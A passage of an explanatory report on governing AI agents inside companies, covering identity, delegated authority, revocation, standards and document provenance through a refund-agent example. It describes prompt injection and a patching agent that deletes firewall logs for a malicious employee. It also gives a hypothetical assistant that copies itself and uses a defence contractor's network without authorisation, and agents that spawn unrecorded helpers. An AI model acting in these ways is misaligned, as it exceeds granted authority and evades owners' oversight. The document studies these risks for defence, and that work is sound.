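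Companies built login systems for people and later extended them to service accounts and other machine identities. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, every extension relied on the assumption that "the identity itself does not make decisions". That assumption is false for the refund agent, because the model chooses which refunds to request.

### Five properties that fit neither model

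The retailer can run one refund agent in the morning and 200 by lunchtime, all with the same model, instructions and tools. It can't copy human representatives this way. New recruits bring their own habits, and one who misreads the refund policy usually makes that mistake alone, whereas every copy of an agent may make it at once. A bug in ordinary software spreads just as widely, but engineers can reproduce it and test the fix. Copies of an agent start out alike but diverge as they read different emails, so a fault can be as widespread as a software bug and as hard to reproduce as a human mistake.

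Copying also makes it hard to tell which agent did something. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case in which a home assistant starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, with help from other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one chose to use that network. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes one agent from another as a lasting unit with consistent goals. An employee's login normally provides both, because one person is behind it.

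Some agents can start other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent can create temporary helpers, or lasting copies with their own workflows, without any record of the authority they act under. In contrast, a representative needs someone's approval to take on an assistant, and a corporation has to register a subsidiary. Ordinary programs also start other programs, but engineers can find the instruction in the code. The refund agent might start a helper to search old emails during a difficult complaint, and nobody will switch the helper off if they don't know it exists.

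Reviewing an agent's work afterwards offers limited protection, because a fast agent may have done a great deal by the time anyone looks. Companies surveyed by the security vendor Trellix took about seven hours on average to detect an insider incident (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). An agent that issued a refund every ten seconds would issue about 2,500 refunds in that time. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that one person cannot supervise even a single agent working at this pace, let alone any others it creates.

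Text can also redirect an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other cyber security agencies, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to files across the system. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the employee has no authority to do so. An ordinary patching program could not have acted on the second request, and a human administrator might have asked why anyone wanted the logs deleted. People can be tricked too, but an email that misleads one copy of an agent may mislead every copy, while a trick that fools one representative may not fool another.

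Finally, an update can change how an agent behaves while its name, login and permissions stay the same. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chevron's chief data and analytics officer as saying that the company receives model updates "every couple of months". If the refund agent has paid 10,000 refunds correctly, it may have handled some of them with a model it no longer uses. A representative's record stays informative for longer because people rarely change so abruptly. After an update, the retailer might have to move the agent back down the autonomy ladder and restore its authority as it builds a new record.

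### Agents as powerful insiders

Security teams cover some of this under insider risk, the danger from people who have legitimate access, whether they mean harm, make a mistake or lose their password to an attacker. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the term to AI in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*.

Nadella argues that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a specific path through its code, but nobody can attribute a model's output to particular training data or weights, the numbers set during training. Companies nonetheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He argues that a company remains responsible for the results, whatever its supplier promises, and should treat models as insiders because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised",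 even without malice. Constantin (2026) notes in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that he would treat both closed and open-weight models this way, including those that companies download and run themselves.

Companies already know how to contain powerful insiders. They establish who each person is, limit their privileges and log their actions. Nadella wants the same controls for models, placed outside the model so that it can't bypass them. He traces this requirement to computer security in the 1970s, so his proposal draws on the control of software as well as the management of staff.

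Nadella also warns against relying on models to supervise one another. They can usefully test each other's work, but a company may end up with one opaque model monitoring another. He therefore wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read. For a refund, that evidence might be the payment system's own log.

The insider comparison is harsher than the staff comparison. Most companies trust a representative within limits and investigate when something looks wrong, whereas Nadella tells them to "assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start". He also wants an emergency brake, so that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Managers have no equivalent for a human representative beyond suspending their login. The brake would be harder to apply to 200 copies of a refund agent and their helpers than to a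 single agent, because it has to reach all of them. Stopping an agent mid-refund could also leave the customer paid but the order record unchanged, so the retailer would need a way to find and repair unfinished work.

Microsoft sells identity and monitoring software that could supply many of these controls. Nadella's advice against basing an important outcome on one model alone also suits a cloud company that offers models from several developers. His reasons for keeping the controls outside the model still hold for a company that buys nothing from Microsoft.

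In the Trellix survey, 78% of security chiefs included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. That figure doesn't show whether they see agents as different from other programs, and the classification doesn't settle how to manage agents. OODA Loop's *Your identity governance wasn't built for AI agents* describes a room of security chiefs asking whether to manage agents' identities much like human ones or to rethink the approach from the ground up.

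Whether to treat an agent as a third kind of actor may depend on the type of agent. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly separates agents that work through an employee's credentials from those that companies build into workflows with their own permissions. It describes the built-in agents as more dangerous because no named person is accountable for them. A refund agent that runs overnight would have the same problem unless the retailer gave it an owner.

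### Tool, coworker or legal entity

Six months before Kropp and colleagues warned against treating agents as employees, Ransbotham and colleagues, who included other BCG consultants, recommended treating AI agents partly as coworkers. They wrote their report for *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG, which sponsored the research. They surveyed 2,102 people and interviewed 11 executives. In the survey, 76% said that agentic AI was more like a coworker than a tool.

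The report's thesis is that an agent is both, so a company has to manage "artificial colleagues that we own like equipment but must supervise like people". Ransbotham and colleagues divide the resulting difficulties into four tensions:

- Flexibility: a standardised process lets an agent handle more work, but too much standardisation removes its ability to deal with odd cases.
- Investment: equipment loses value on a predictable schedule and staff gain value with experience, while an agent can become outdated and improve through further training at the same time.
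- Control: supervision catches errors but slows the agent down. Truist Bank uses human review for some AI systems and lets others run without it, depending on the risk.
- Scope: a company can add an agent to an existing process quickly or redesign the process around it, but the technology may have moved on before a long redesign is finished.

These tensions explain why departments argue over agents. The retailer's finance staff ask what the refund agent will cost over three years, while its customer-service managers ask who will correct it. But the tension over scope arises with any large software project. The survey is also weak evidence about how best to manage agents, because it records what people think agents resemble.

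Arbel and colleagues go much further. They argue that holding humans liable will not always be enough, because agents already make decisions no person reviews and pursue goals that can differ from their users'. They reject the idea that an agent has nothing to lose, reasoning that a capable agent would avoid an action if the penalty set back its goals and fell on the right agent. They therefore propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power, which the AIs would try not to lose to fines or to other AIs with different goals.

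The proposal depends on agents having goals that last from one task to the next. A refund agent that starts afresh with each complaint may have no such goals, in which case a fine would give it no reason to behave differently. The argument is stronger for a long-running agent that manages a budget.

### The objection that existing controls would do

Treating agents as a third kind of actor can add administrative work. Ransbotham and colleagues recommend an "HR for agents" function to onboard, evaluate and retire agents; regular formal negotiations among IT, HR and business units over what AI may decide; and monthly investment reviews. The retailer could spend more time on this work than its refund agent saves. Ransbotham and colleagues also praise companies whose governance can cope with lasting uncertainty over whether a person or an agent is responsible for a decision. But if it is unclear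 who is responsible for a refund, no one has a clear duty to check it.

Vendors also have a commercial interest in the new category. AppViewX's *AI Agents* calls agents "a third identity class" and presents the company's own product as the way to govern them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which have no such product to sell, write that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to handle agents within established cyber security frameworks.

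In the same guidance, however, the agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and they recommend controls that an ordinary software inventory may lack. They advise companies to compare their register of agents with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any missing from the register. Companies should also stop agents from changing their own privileges or delegating without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Companies have trusted ordinary software with payroll for decades, so this advice implies that agents differ from such software in a way that matters.

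Each of the five properties has a precedent in people or programs, but agents are difficult to manage because they combine all five. This combination justifies extra entries in the register and extra tests after a model update. The retailer's security team can keep the register and its head of customer service can own the agent, so the retailer doesn't need a new department.

### What the three views share and where they part

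Supporters of all three views broadly accept that each agent needs a human owner, narrow access and records of what it did. Connolly, who runs the security firm Toro Solutions, says in *The leadership dilemma* that traditional management structures cannot govern agents, but still recommends treating each one as a "governed member of the workforce" with an owner, least privilege and logs.

The three views differ on whether an agent needs its own identity. Telang and colleagues want every agent to have one, as every employee does. Someone who regards the agent as software might accept a dedicated service account with narrow access, since that already separates its actions from those of other programs. If agents are a third kind of actor, the record of each action should also show which copy of the agent acted, what started it and which model it was using.

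People also disagree about whether a company can let an agent judge its own sources. Managers expect an experienced representative to notice an outdated policy, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises that agents consider how far to trust a source. But an attacker who can redirect an agent through text can also influence that judgement. This favours having separate software label the sources and limit what the agent may do after reading an untrusted one.

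Those who compare agents to staff rely heavily on instructions, such as Fuller's job descriptions. Nadella and the researchers who treat the model as an untrusted component rely on enforced limits, and Telang and colleagues use both instructions and limits.

The manager who supervises the agent could be blamed, as could whoever approved its access and launch, or the company as a whole, which Nadella says cannot avoid blame by pointing to its supplier. Arbel and colleagues would add the AI-run entity itself to this list.

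The last dispute is over whether to call agents employees. Defenders of the label say it helps managers find familiar controls, and Ransbotham and colleagues suggest that thinking of an agent as a coworker encourages companies to learn from its mistakes. Kropp and colleagues think the label makes people check agents less. The term "insider risk" also compares an agent to a person, but one the company has been told to watch.

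## Whose authority does an agent act under?

When the refund agent requests a payment, the payment system pays if the credential sent with the request permits the transaction. It cannot check whether the refund is fair. Somebody at the retailer chose the credential, perhaps because it was the quickest way to get a pilot running. That choice determines whose name appears in the log and how much a mistake can cost.

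Kalyanasundaram writes in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that companies typically add agents to existing login systems by treating them as human users, shared service accounts or simple programs. Like Telang and colleagues, Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity software company WSO2, wants each agent to have its own identity.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account. An engineer copies the key for the retailer's payments account into the agent's configuration. When the model requests the $80 kettle refund, the agent's software attaches the key, and the payment system allows the refund because this account may issue credits of any size. The gift-card program and the nightly reconciliation program use the same account, so the log doesn't show which entries are the agent's refunds.

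A fault in the agent can reach everything any of those programs needs, including the $5,000 credit. The agent is also hard to switch off. The AI-software vendor DataRobot points out in *What a first-class agent identity actually is* that revoking a shared account for one agent revokes it for all of them, so stopping refunds would stop gift cards too. The key is also a risk because, as NIST notes, a static key does not prove identity and works for any person or program that obtains it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that developers typically create these credentials with standing permissions that nobody reviews.

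Alternatively, the agent can use an employee's login. A customer-service representative signs in, and the agent works inside that session or uses the representative's password. The payment system applies the representative's $500 limit and blocks the $5,000 credit. But the log attributes every refund to the representative, including those the representative never saw. The OpenID Foundation (2026) compares this to giving another person your password. If the agent does something unauthorised, investigators cannot tell whether the representative or the agent was responsible. Members of the group report that private equity firms have deployed assistants this way on SharePoint and email.

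A borrowed login gives the agent a lower payment limit but wider access to data, including the representative's email, customer files and payslips, none of which it needs for a kettle. Its access also changes with the representative's job. If the representative becomes a team leader with a $2,000 limit, the agent gets that limit too, although nobody decided that it should.

Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and receives limited authority for a particular task. The representative assigns it the kettle complaint, and the company's login server issues a temporary credential that names the representative, the agent and the order. The payment system checks all three before it pays. The log then shows that the refund agent paid $80 for this order on the representative's behalf. A fault can affect only that order, and only until the credential expires. South's white paper recommends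 delegation over impersonation because the agent proves what it may do while remaining distinguishable from the user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that the credential also list the permitted tools and types of action, the places the agent may send data, and a budget.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes separate records for an agent's ownership and for the temporary permissions delegated to it, so that the human responsible for the agent can still be identified after a permission expires. At the retailer, the representative's delegation might last an hour, while the head of customer service owns the agent for as long as it exists.

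This arrangement takes more work because the retailer has to run a server that issues the credentials, and its payment system must be able to read them. If an old payment system accepts only a username and password, the retailer can put an intermediary in front of it to check the delegation and keep the password away from the agent.

### The confused deputy

An agent with its own broad access can also let people do things they don't have permission to do themselves. Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One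 customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills with debugging output.

The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which it was using for each file. He favoured solving this with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, and the file's name alone would not be enough to make the compiler write to it.

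Now suppose the refund agent runs on the shared payments account and a representative with a $500 limit asks it for a $2,000 refund. The payment system would have blocked the representative, but it approves the refund because the request comes from the shared account. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, the patching agent that deleted firewall logs for a malicious employee was the same kind of confused deputy. Prompt injection extends the problem to outsiders, since a customer may write an email that gets the agent to use permissions the customer lacks.

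Hardy's compiler had fixed code, so its programmers could have marked which permission went with which file. But the refund agent chooses its requests as it runs, and one request may draw on the representative's instruction, the policy and the customer's email. Having the payment system check the authority that the representative delegated is safer than relying on the agent to keep these sources apart.

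### Working out what the refund agent may do

Suppose the representative may refund up to $500, the retailer lets the agent refund up to $200 unattended, and the task covers one order. The agent may do only what all three permit:

effective authority = employee's authority ∩ agent's authority ∩ task's authority

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets of permitted actions. For amounts, the overlap is the lowest limit, which is $200. For orders, it is the single order in the task. The agent may therefore refund up to $200 on the kettle order and nothing on any other. The three arrangements treat the same requests very differently:

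| What the agent requests | Shared payments account | Representative's login | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 on the kettle order | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| $300 on the kettle order | Paid | Paid | Held for the representative's approval |
| $80 on another customer's order | Paid | Paid | Refused |
| $5,000 credit on the kettle order | Paid | Blocked | Refused |
| The representative's payslip | Refused, if the account covers only payments | Opened | Refused |

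Each term prevents a different failure. Without the employee's limit, a trainee allowed to refund $50 could have the agent refund $200. Without the agent's limit, the agent could refund $500 with nobody watching. If the credential did not name the order, a misleading email might lead the agent to refund someone else's purchase.

The calculation leaves some decisions to the retailer. A $200 refund on an $80 kettle is within the agent's authority but wrong, so the validation layer has to compare the refund with the price. The limit should also cover the task's total, because an agent that may pay $200 at a time could make three such payments. When the agent works overnight, no representative is present to supply the first term of the calculation. The head of customer service could issue a standing delegation instead, but someone has to decide how much authority it grants.

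### Passing the task to a second agent

Suppose the refund agent hands the payment to a payments agent, which the finance department also uses to pay suppliers up to $10,000. If the payments agent applies its own limit, the refund agent can obtain $10,000 by requesting it, and the retailer has created another confused deputy. Each agent must instead pass on only the authority that the next task needs. The refund agent has established that the kettle cost $80, so it passes on permission to make one refund of up to $80, on this order, within ten minutes. If the payments agent starts a helper to look up the customer's card, the helper gets permission only to read one payment record.

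If A₁ is the refund agent's effective authority and A₂ is the payments agent's for this task, then A₂ ⊆ A₁, meaning that the payments agent has no authority for this task that the refund agent lacks. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) applies the same rule to agents that start other agents and recommends giving the new agent only the tools, data and contacts its task needs. This limits how much an attacker gains by misleading one agent in the chain, but it is hard to arrange because agents may request and pass on permissions while running.

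Cryptography can enforce part of the rule. Some credentials let a holder add restrictions, but not remove any, before passing the credential on. A later agent could reduce the $80 limit to $50 but could not raise it to $800. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a review of research from 2024 to 2026, notes that choosing the restrictions may still depend on a language model. The cryptography stops authority from growing, but if the first agent wrongly decides that the kettle cost $180, later agents will receive a credential based on that mistake.

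Authority can also grow even when every agent stays within its limit. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, which may each buy one item and so can buy two together. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before acting. The system must check and reserve the allowance in a single step so that two agents cannot both claim the last item. *Provable Authority* (2026) builds this into a protocol that reserves capacity against both individual and total limits, then issues a single-use credential.

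Retries cause a similar problem. If the payment system does not respond, the refund may or may not have gone through. Ordinary software repeats the request under the same identifier, so the payment system can detect the duplicate. But an agent may try something else, such as issuing store credit. That request carries a different identifier, so the customer may receive both the refund and the credit.

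### How revocation travels

The representative now learns that the customer is committing fraud and cancels the task. Revoking the refund agent's credential is not enough, because the payments agent and its helper already hold credentials derived from it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) notes that a credential can still be valid after a security incident higher up the chain has made it unsafe to use.

Revocation therefore has to follow the same path as delegation. The retailer could have every service check a live record before each action, so that revocation takes effect quickly, but every payment would then depend on that record being available. It could also issue credentials that expire within minutes, which is simpler but lets a revoked agent keep acting until they expire. Many companies would probably want both for payments. The payments agent also serves the finance department, so the retailer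 needs to cancel this one delegation without stopping supplier payments. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang review, does this by letting a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid.

Revoking an agent's authority faster does not solve the whole problem, because some of the work may already be done. Revocation can stop the agent from reading the customer's records again, but the copy it has already saved needs separate controls. If the payment system has received the request, someone has to cancel it there. If the agent has emailed the customer's address to a courier, changing permissions cannot recall it. If the payment request timed out, revocation prevents a second attempt but does not show whether the first payment went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the unresolved request and keeping its share of the allowance reserved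 until the service confirms what happened.

### What the standards do

Companies can build most of what delegation requires from standards they already use for staff and software. OAuth, which governs permission to use a service, is usually what lets a calendar app read someone's email without their password. The app receives a token, a small signed file listing what its holder may do and when the permission expires. A basic token may identify only the user, in which case an agent holding it looks like that user. An extension called Token Exchange adds a field for the party acting on the user's behalf, so the payment system can identify both the user and the agent. OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, establishes who has signed in.

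OAuth permissions are often as broad as "may write to payments". According to NIST, newer extensions address this and other weaknesses. Rich Authorization Requests can describe a specific action, such as a refund of up to $200 on one order. Transaction Tokens, still in development, would carry the original authorisation down a chain of people and agents, narrowing it at each step. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key held by its rightful user, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its own guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

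SPIFFE gives an identity to a running program, which engineers call a workload. The program proves to a local service that it is what it claims to be and receives a cryptographic identity document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says these documents last minutes and are replaced automatically, so nobody has to store a permanent key in a file. SPIFFE establishes that a program is the refund agent, while OAuth can convey that a representative has authorised it to pay for a kettle.

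SCIM automates creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. When an employee leaves, it can close their accounts in payroll, email and the order database together. Booth and colleagues suggest that it could do the same for agents. SCIM doesn't check identities at login or control what anyone may do.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which agents find and use tools, and it relies on OAuth for permission. It also lets a tool ask the user for more information partway through a task. NIST warns that tools could use this feature to collect passwords, which would mean the agent was again using the user's login. MCP's rules advise against this.

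For the kettle refund, SCIM would create the refund agent's account in the payment system, and SPIFFE would identify the running copy of the agent. The login server would then issue an OAuth token naming the representative and the agent, and the agent would present the token when it called the payment tool through MCP. Zhou and Zhang caution that MCP and a similar protocol for communication between agents standardise only logins and coarse permissions. The retailer would therefore have to add the $200 limit and the order number.

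The standards also help only if vendors adopt them. South's white paper warned in 2025 that vendors might each build their own identity systems, forcing developers to connect them one by one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) found that agent platforms and security products were increasingly issuing their own identifiers, "each under its own schema".

### NIST's work on agent identity

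NIST hopes to show companies how to combine these standards. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which proposes a demonstration project, and asked industry what the project should cover. Some of the NCCoE's questions are basic, such as what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that identity should last or exist only for one task, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The NCCoE also asks whether a user who may read several sources separately is entitled to see an agent's answer that combines them.

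The project would focus on agents inside companies, where one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it enters. These could include office assistants, security agents and agents that write and release software. The project would initially leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. The retailer's refund agent would be in scope, but a shopping agent that a customer sends to claim a refund would not.

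*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. One respondent, the identity vendor SpruceID, wanted the demonstration to compare OAuth delegation with capability-based credentials, which descend from the idea Hardy favoured. NIST reported in its August post on the comments that companies and identity vendors agree on giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. NIST also warned against asking people to approve too much, because users may start clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving.

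That post promised a sequel on the principles behind durable agent identity. NIST published it on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Clancy. The NCCoE now also provides a summary of the comments on its project page and takes feedback on a rolling basis. NIST plans to build working examples from commercial products and publish a guide to them, which should give companies better evidence than a list of compatible standards.

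### What researchers have not solved

According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), practices such as separating the decision to allow an action from the enforcement of that decision are decades old and well validated. The paper also finds that recent systems for agents share an architecture that still lacks independent validation. Companies therefore have good reasons to prefer delegation over a shared account, but little outside evidence on how well any particular delegation system works.

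Zhou and Zhang identify several problems that remain even when each component works correctly. One is that a restriction can be lost between components. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that allows the agent to send mail without restricting the content or recipient. Because the credential is genuine, the mail service would accept a message to Bob. The retailer would have the same problem if permission to refund up to $200 on one order became a general permission to issue refunds.

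One proposal is to write an "effect contract" for each tool, listing the data it may access or send and the changes it may make. Software could compare the contract with the policy before each action. But the contract has to stay accurate, and a supplier's tool may start forwarding data to another company without any change to how agents call it.

Another problem begins before anyone grants permission. An agent could assess the kettle claim from the customer's photograph and the order record, or it could send the customer's whole purchase history to an outside fraud-scoring service. A system that gives the second plan exactly the permissions it needs has satisfied least privilege in a narrow sense, although the task never required that access. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for a plan π, among those that do the job well enough, such that

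A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the authority the plan needs and G is the authority the agent already has. If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for more or offer a reduced result. This gives no simple answer when one plan reads more sensitive data and another shares data more widely, since companies may reasonably disagree about which is worse.

Researchers also lack good ways to recover from interrupted work that spans several services. One service may let the agent cancel a request, another may only detect duplicates, and a third may do neither. Tests tend to miss recovery failures and excessive permissions because a successful run may involve no timeouts and never use the extra permissions. For example, an agent that can issue refunds of up to $5,000 each looks safe in the log if it pays 1,000 refunds of $80. Zhou and Zhang propose test environments that introduce timeouts, simultaneous requests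 and permission changes, and that also measure what an agent could have done.

### How well the staff analogy fits

The procedures for staff who join, change roles or leave also work well for the permanent parts of an agent's identity. If the refund agent moves from refunds to exchanges, for example, someone removes the payment access it no longer needs. *Provable Authority* goes further and checks agents against the same organisational record of authority that governs human delegates. This suits the retailer, because a manager who lowers the refund limit during a fraud investigation would want the change to apply to staff and agents alike.

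The analogy is less useful for short-lived copies of an agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) notes that traditional identity systems assume long-lived human accounts, whereas agents may exist briefly, update themselves and act for many users at once. If the retailer runs 200 copies of the refund agent at lunchtime, a shared login would hide which copy made a mistake, but 200 permanent accounts would clutter the register with copies that no longer exist. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) suggests distinguishing the logical agent from the copy currently running. The retailer could then register the refund agent once and give each copy a temporary identity linked to that entry.

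Because each copy may serve several representatives, it also needs a separate delegation for each task. The Coalition also proposes tying an agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking that signature at every critical operation. An altered agent would fail the check even if its name had not changed. Staff management has no equivalent, because an employee remains the same person from one task to the next. The check may be difficult to apply when an outside supplier runs the model and does not provide a signature for each version.

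The joining procedure is hard to apply when agents start other agents. A manager who can take a week to approve a new representative has no time to approve a helper agent that exists for eight seconds. The retailer therefore has to decide beforehand which agents may create helpers, how many, and what authority they may pass on. It also needs software that records which agent created each helper and removes the helper's access when the task ends.

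The analogy is weakest when nobody knows what access the work will require. Companies give employees permissions that suit a role and last for months, and an employee who needs something unusual asks for it. An agent can ask too, but it may do so dozens of times a day, and the people approving its requests may stop checking them. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising the work in stages. The refund agent could start with permission to read the order and the delivery record, and get permission to issue a payment only after it has established which item was damaged and how much the customer paid.

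## Which information may an agent act on?

Authorising a refund in stages helps only if the agent gets the facts right at each stage. An agent with exactly the access it needs can still pay the wrong amount if it relies on the wrong text. The company may have written that text, but it may be out of date or conflict with another company source. An outsider may also have planted it, which is called prompt injection. These problems need different defences, because a company can put an end date on its own policies but cannot control what outsiders write.

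### The HR agent and the 2022 policy

Telang and colleagues sketch an example in which an HR agent applies an outdated policy to a dismissal. To fill in the details, suppose a manager asks the agent how to dismiss an employee for poor performance. The agent searches HR's documents, and the search software returns the passages closest in meaning to the question. The 2022 policy and the current one score about equally well because both cover this subject. The agent relies on the old one and tells the manager that one written warning is enough, although the company has required two since July 2025. No component has malfunctioned, but the company may now face a claim for unfair dismissal.

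Better search does not easily solve this. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, points out that every version of a fact matches a question about it, so a search based on similarity does not favor the current one. Murshed compared two ways of storing facts that change, such as which team a player belongs to. For every question, both returned the same statement as the top result. Yet when the statements carried no dates, the accuracy of the final answers differed by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another. The usual measures of search quality ranked the two methods wrongly, while a measure of outdated material in the top five results ranked them correctly. An HR team therefore has to keep the old policy out of the results as well as check that the current one comes first.

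An outdated document can even make a model abandon a correct answer it would have given without the document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which official guidance on medicine, law, software or platform policy had reversed. The researchers asked models about each case, first without any documents and then with one outdated document. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had first got right.

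The company's instructions can make this worse. When Ahmed and colleagues showed the old document to two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, 30% and 37% of the models' correct answers became wrong. When they also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Companies routinely give agents that kind of instruction, as the retailer does when it tells its agent to follow the refund policy.

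Adding a publication date does not help much. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases with a clear changeover from old guidance to new, and varied the date on which the models had to answer while keeping the old document the same. The models barely adjusted their answers. When the researchers stated when the guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Newer models may handle bare dates better, but HR knows when its old policy ended, so it has no reason to leave the model to work that out.

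### What a provenance record needs

A provenance record for the dismissal policy would have at least five fields. The entries below are invented, but they show which field would have prevented the error:

| Field | Entry for the 2022 policy | Would it have stopped the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | HR policy library | No, because the document is genuine |
| Owner | Head of employee relations | Only if someone had asked that person |
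| Version | 3 | Only alongside a record that version 4 exists |
| Effective dates | 1 March 2022 to 30 June 2025 | Yes, if software excludes expired policies |
| Path to the agent | Copy on a shared drive, then document search | No, but it shows where to look for other old copies |

The effective dates work best if ordinary software applies them before the model receives anything. A program that compares today's date with 30 June 2025 will exclude the old policy every time. A search that merely favours newer documents is less effective. When Ahmed and colleagues tested one, it reduced the share of overturned answers by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, even with accurate dates.

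Someone also has to enter the end date. HR staff who publish version 4 may not think to enter one for version 3, let alone for the copy that a manager saved to a shared drive. The owner field shows who is responsible for entering the date, though it would not have stopped the agent.

An agent cannot resolve every conflict between sources by date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test set of 60 invented company-policy topics, each with four successive versions. For some topics, the test includes a recent Slack message that contradicts the official policy. A search that always prefers the newest text would pick the message. If the company has decided that its policy library outranks Slack, the agent can use the source field to choose the official policy instead. If two official sources disagree, the agent should stop and pass the question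 to their owners.

The same test set also includes questions about what a policy said on a particular past date. HR needs to answer such questions because a dismissal in 2026 may depend on whether a manager followed the right procedure in 2024, when version 3 applied. The company should therefore keep old policies and record their dates.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) presents an open specification for records like these. Each document carries an author, a version number, a status and a checksum, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters it. Agents can read only published documents, and companies can require someone other than the author to approve publication. In the paper's motivating example, a procurement agent approves a vendor using a risk threshold the company replaced a year earlier, and nobody can tell afterwards which version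 the agent read.

In a test built around outdated versions, 97% of answers passed with ContextNest and 90% to 93% with ordinary keyword search. The test had only 30 questions, so the gap is one or two answers. ContextNest serves the latest published version by default, and its sample record has a creation date but no effective date. If HR published a policy in December that took effect in January, an agent might apply it a month early.

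A second experiment, by Sulpovar and colleagues, gives a stronger reason to keep records. They repeated identical questions using a common type of similarity search, and the set of documents it returned varied for 80% of the questions. The company therefore has to record the documents when the agent receives them, because rerunning the search later may not show what the agent read.

### Connecting sources, actions and actors

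The company also needs to link each document to what the agent did with it. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) introduces PROV, a general model for this published by W3C, the web standards body. PROV uses three concepts: entities, activities and agents. The documentation for the Python library prov quotes the official definitions. An entity is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a document. An activity happens over time and uses or changes entities. An agent "bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, so the term covers people and organisations as well as software.

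In the dismissal case, version 3 of the policy is an entity and so is the advice the manager received. Preparing the advice is an activity. The HR agent and the manager are both agents in PROV's sense. Standard relations join them:

- The preparation *used* version 3 of the policy.
- The preparation *generated* the advice.
- The preparation *was associated with* the HR agent.
- The HR agent *acted on behalf of* the manager.

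HR can follow these links backwards from the bad advice to the outdated policy. It can also follow them forwards from version 3 to all the other advice that relied on it, and contact the managers who received that advice before they dismiss anyone.

PROV predates agents built on language models, so it has no standard terms for a prompt or a model call. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. The system records each tool the agent runs and the model calls that informed it, including the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. The paper applies it to a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model helps choose the settings for each layer. One bad choice can affect every later layer, so researchers need to trace a flaw back to the decision that caused it.

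Their evaluation shows that software can collect these links, but does not measure how many errors the links help people find. The first version recorded only the agent's name and identifier, although the design allows more to be recorded. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, recommends recording the model's version, the exact input, any estimate of uncertainty and the rule that turned the output into an action. At the retailer, that rule might be the $100 limit that allowed a refund.

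Even a complete record shows only which documents the model received, not how much each one influenced the output. If the HR agent had received versions 3 and 4 together, the record would list both, and HR would have to infer from the advice which one the agent had followed.

### Why a model cannot separate data from commands

These fields offer little protection against a customer who writes a command into a complaint email, because the email is current, it really comes from the customer, and the retailer wants its agent to read it.

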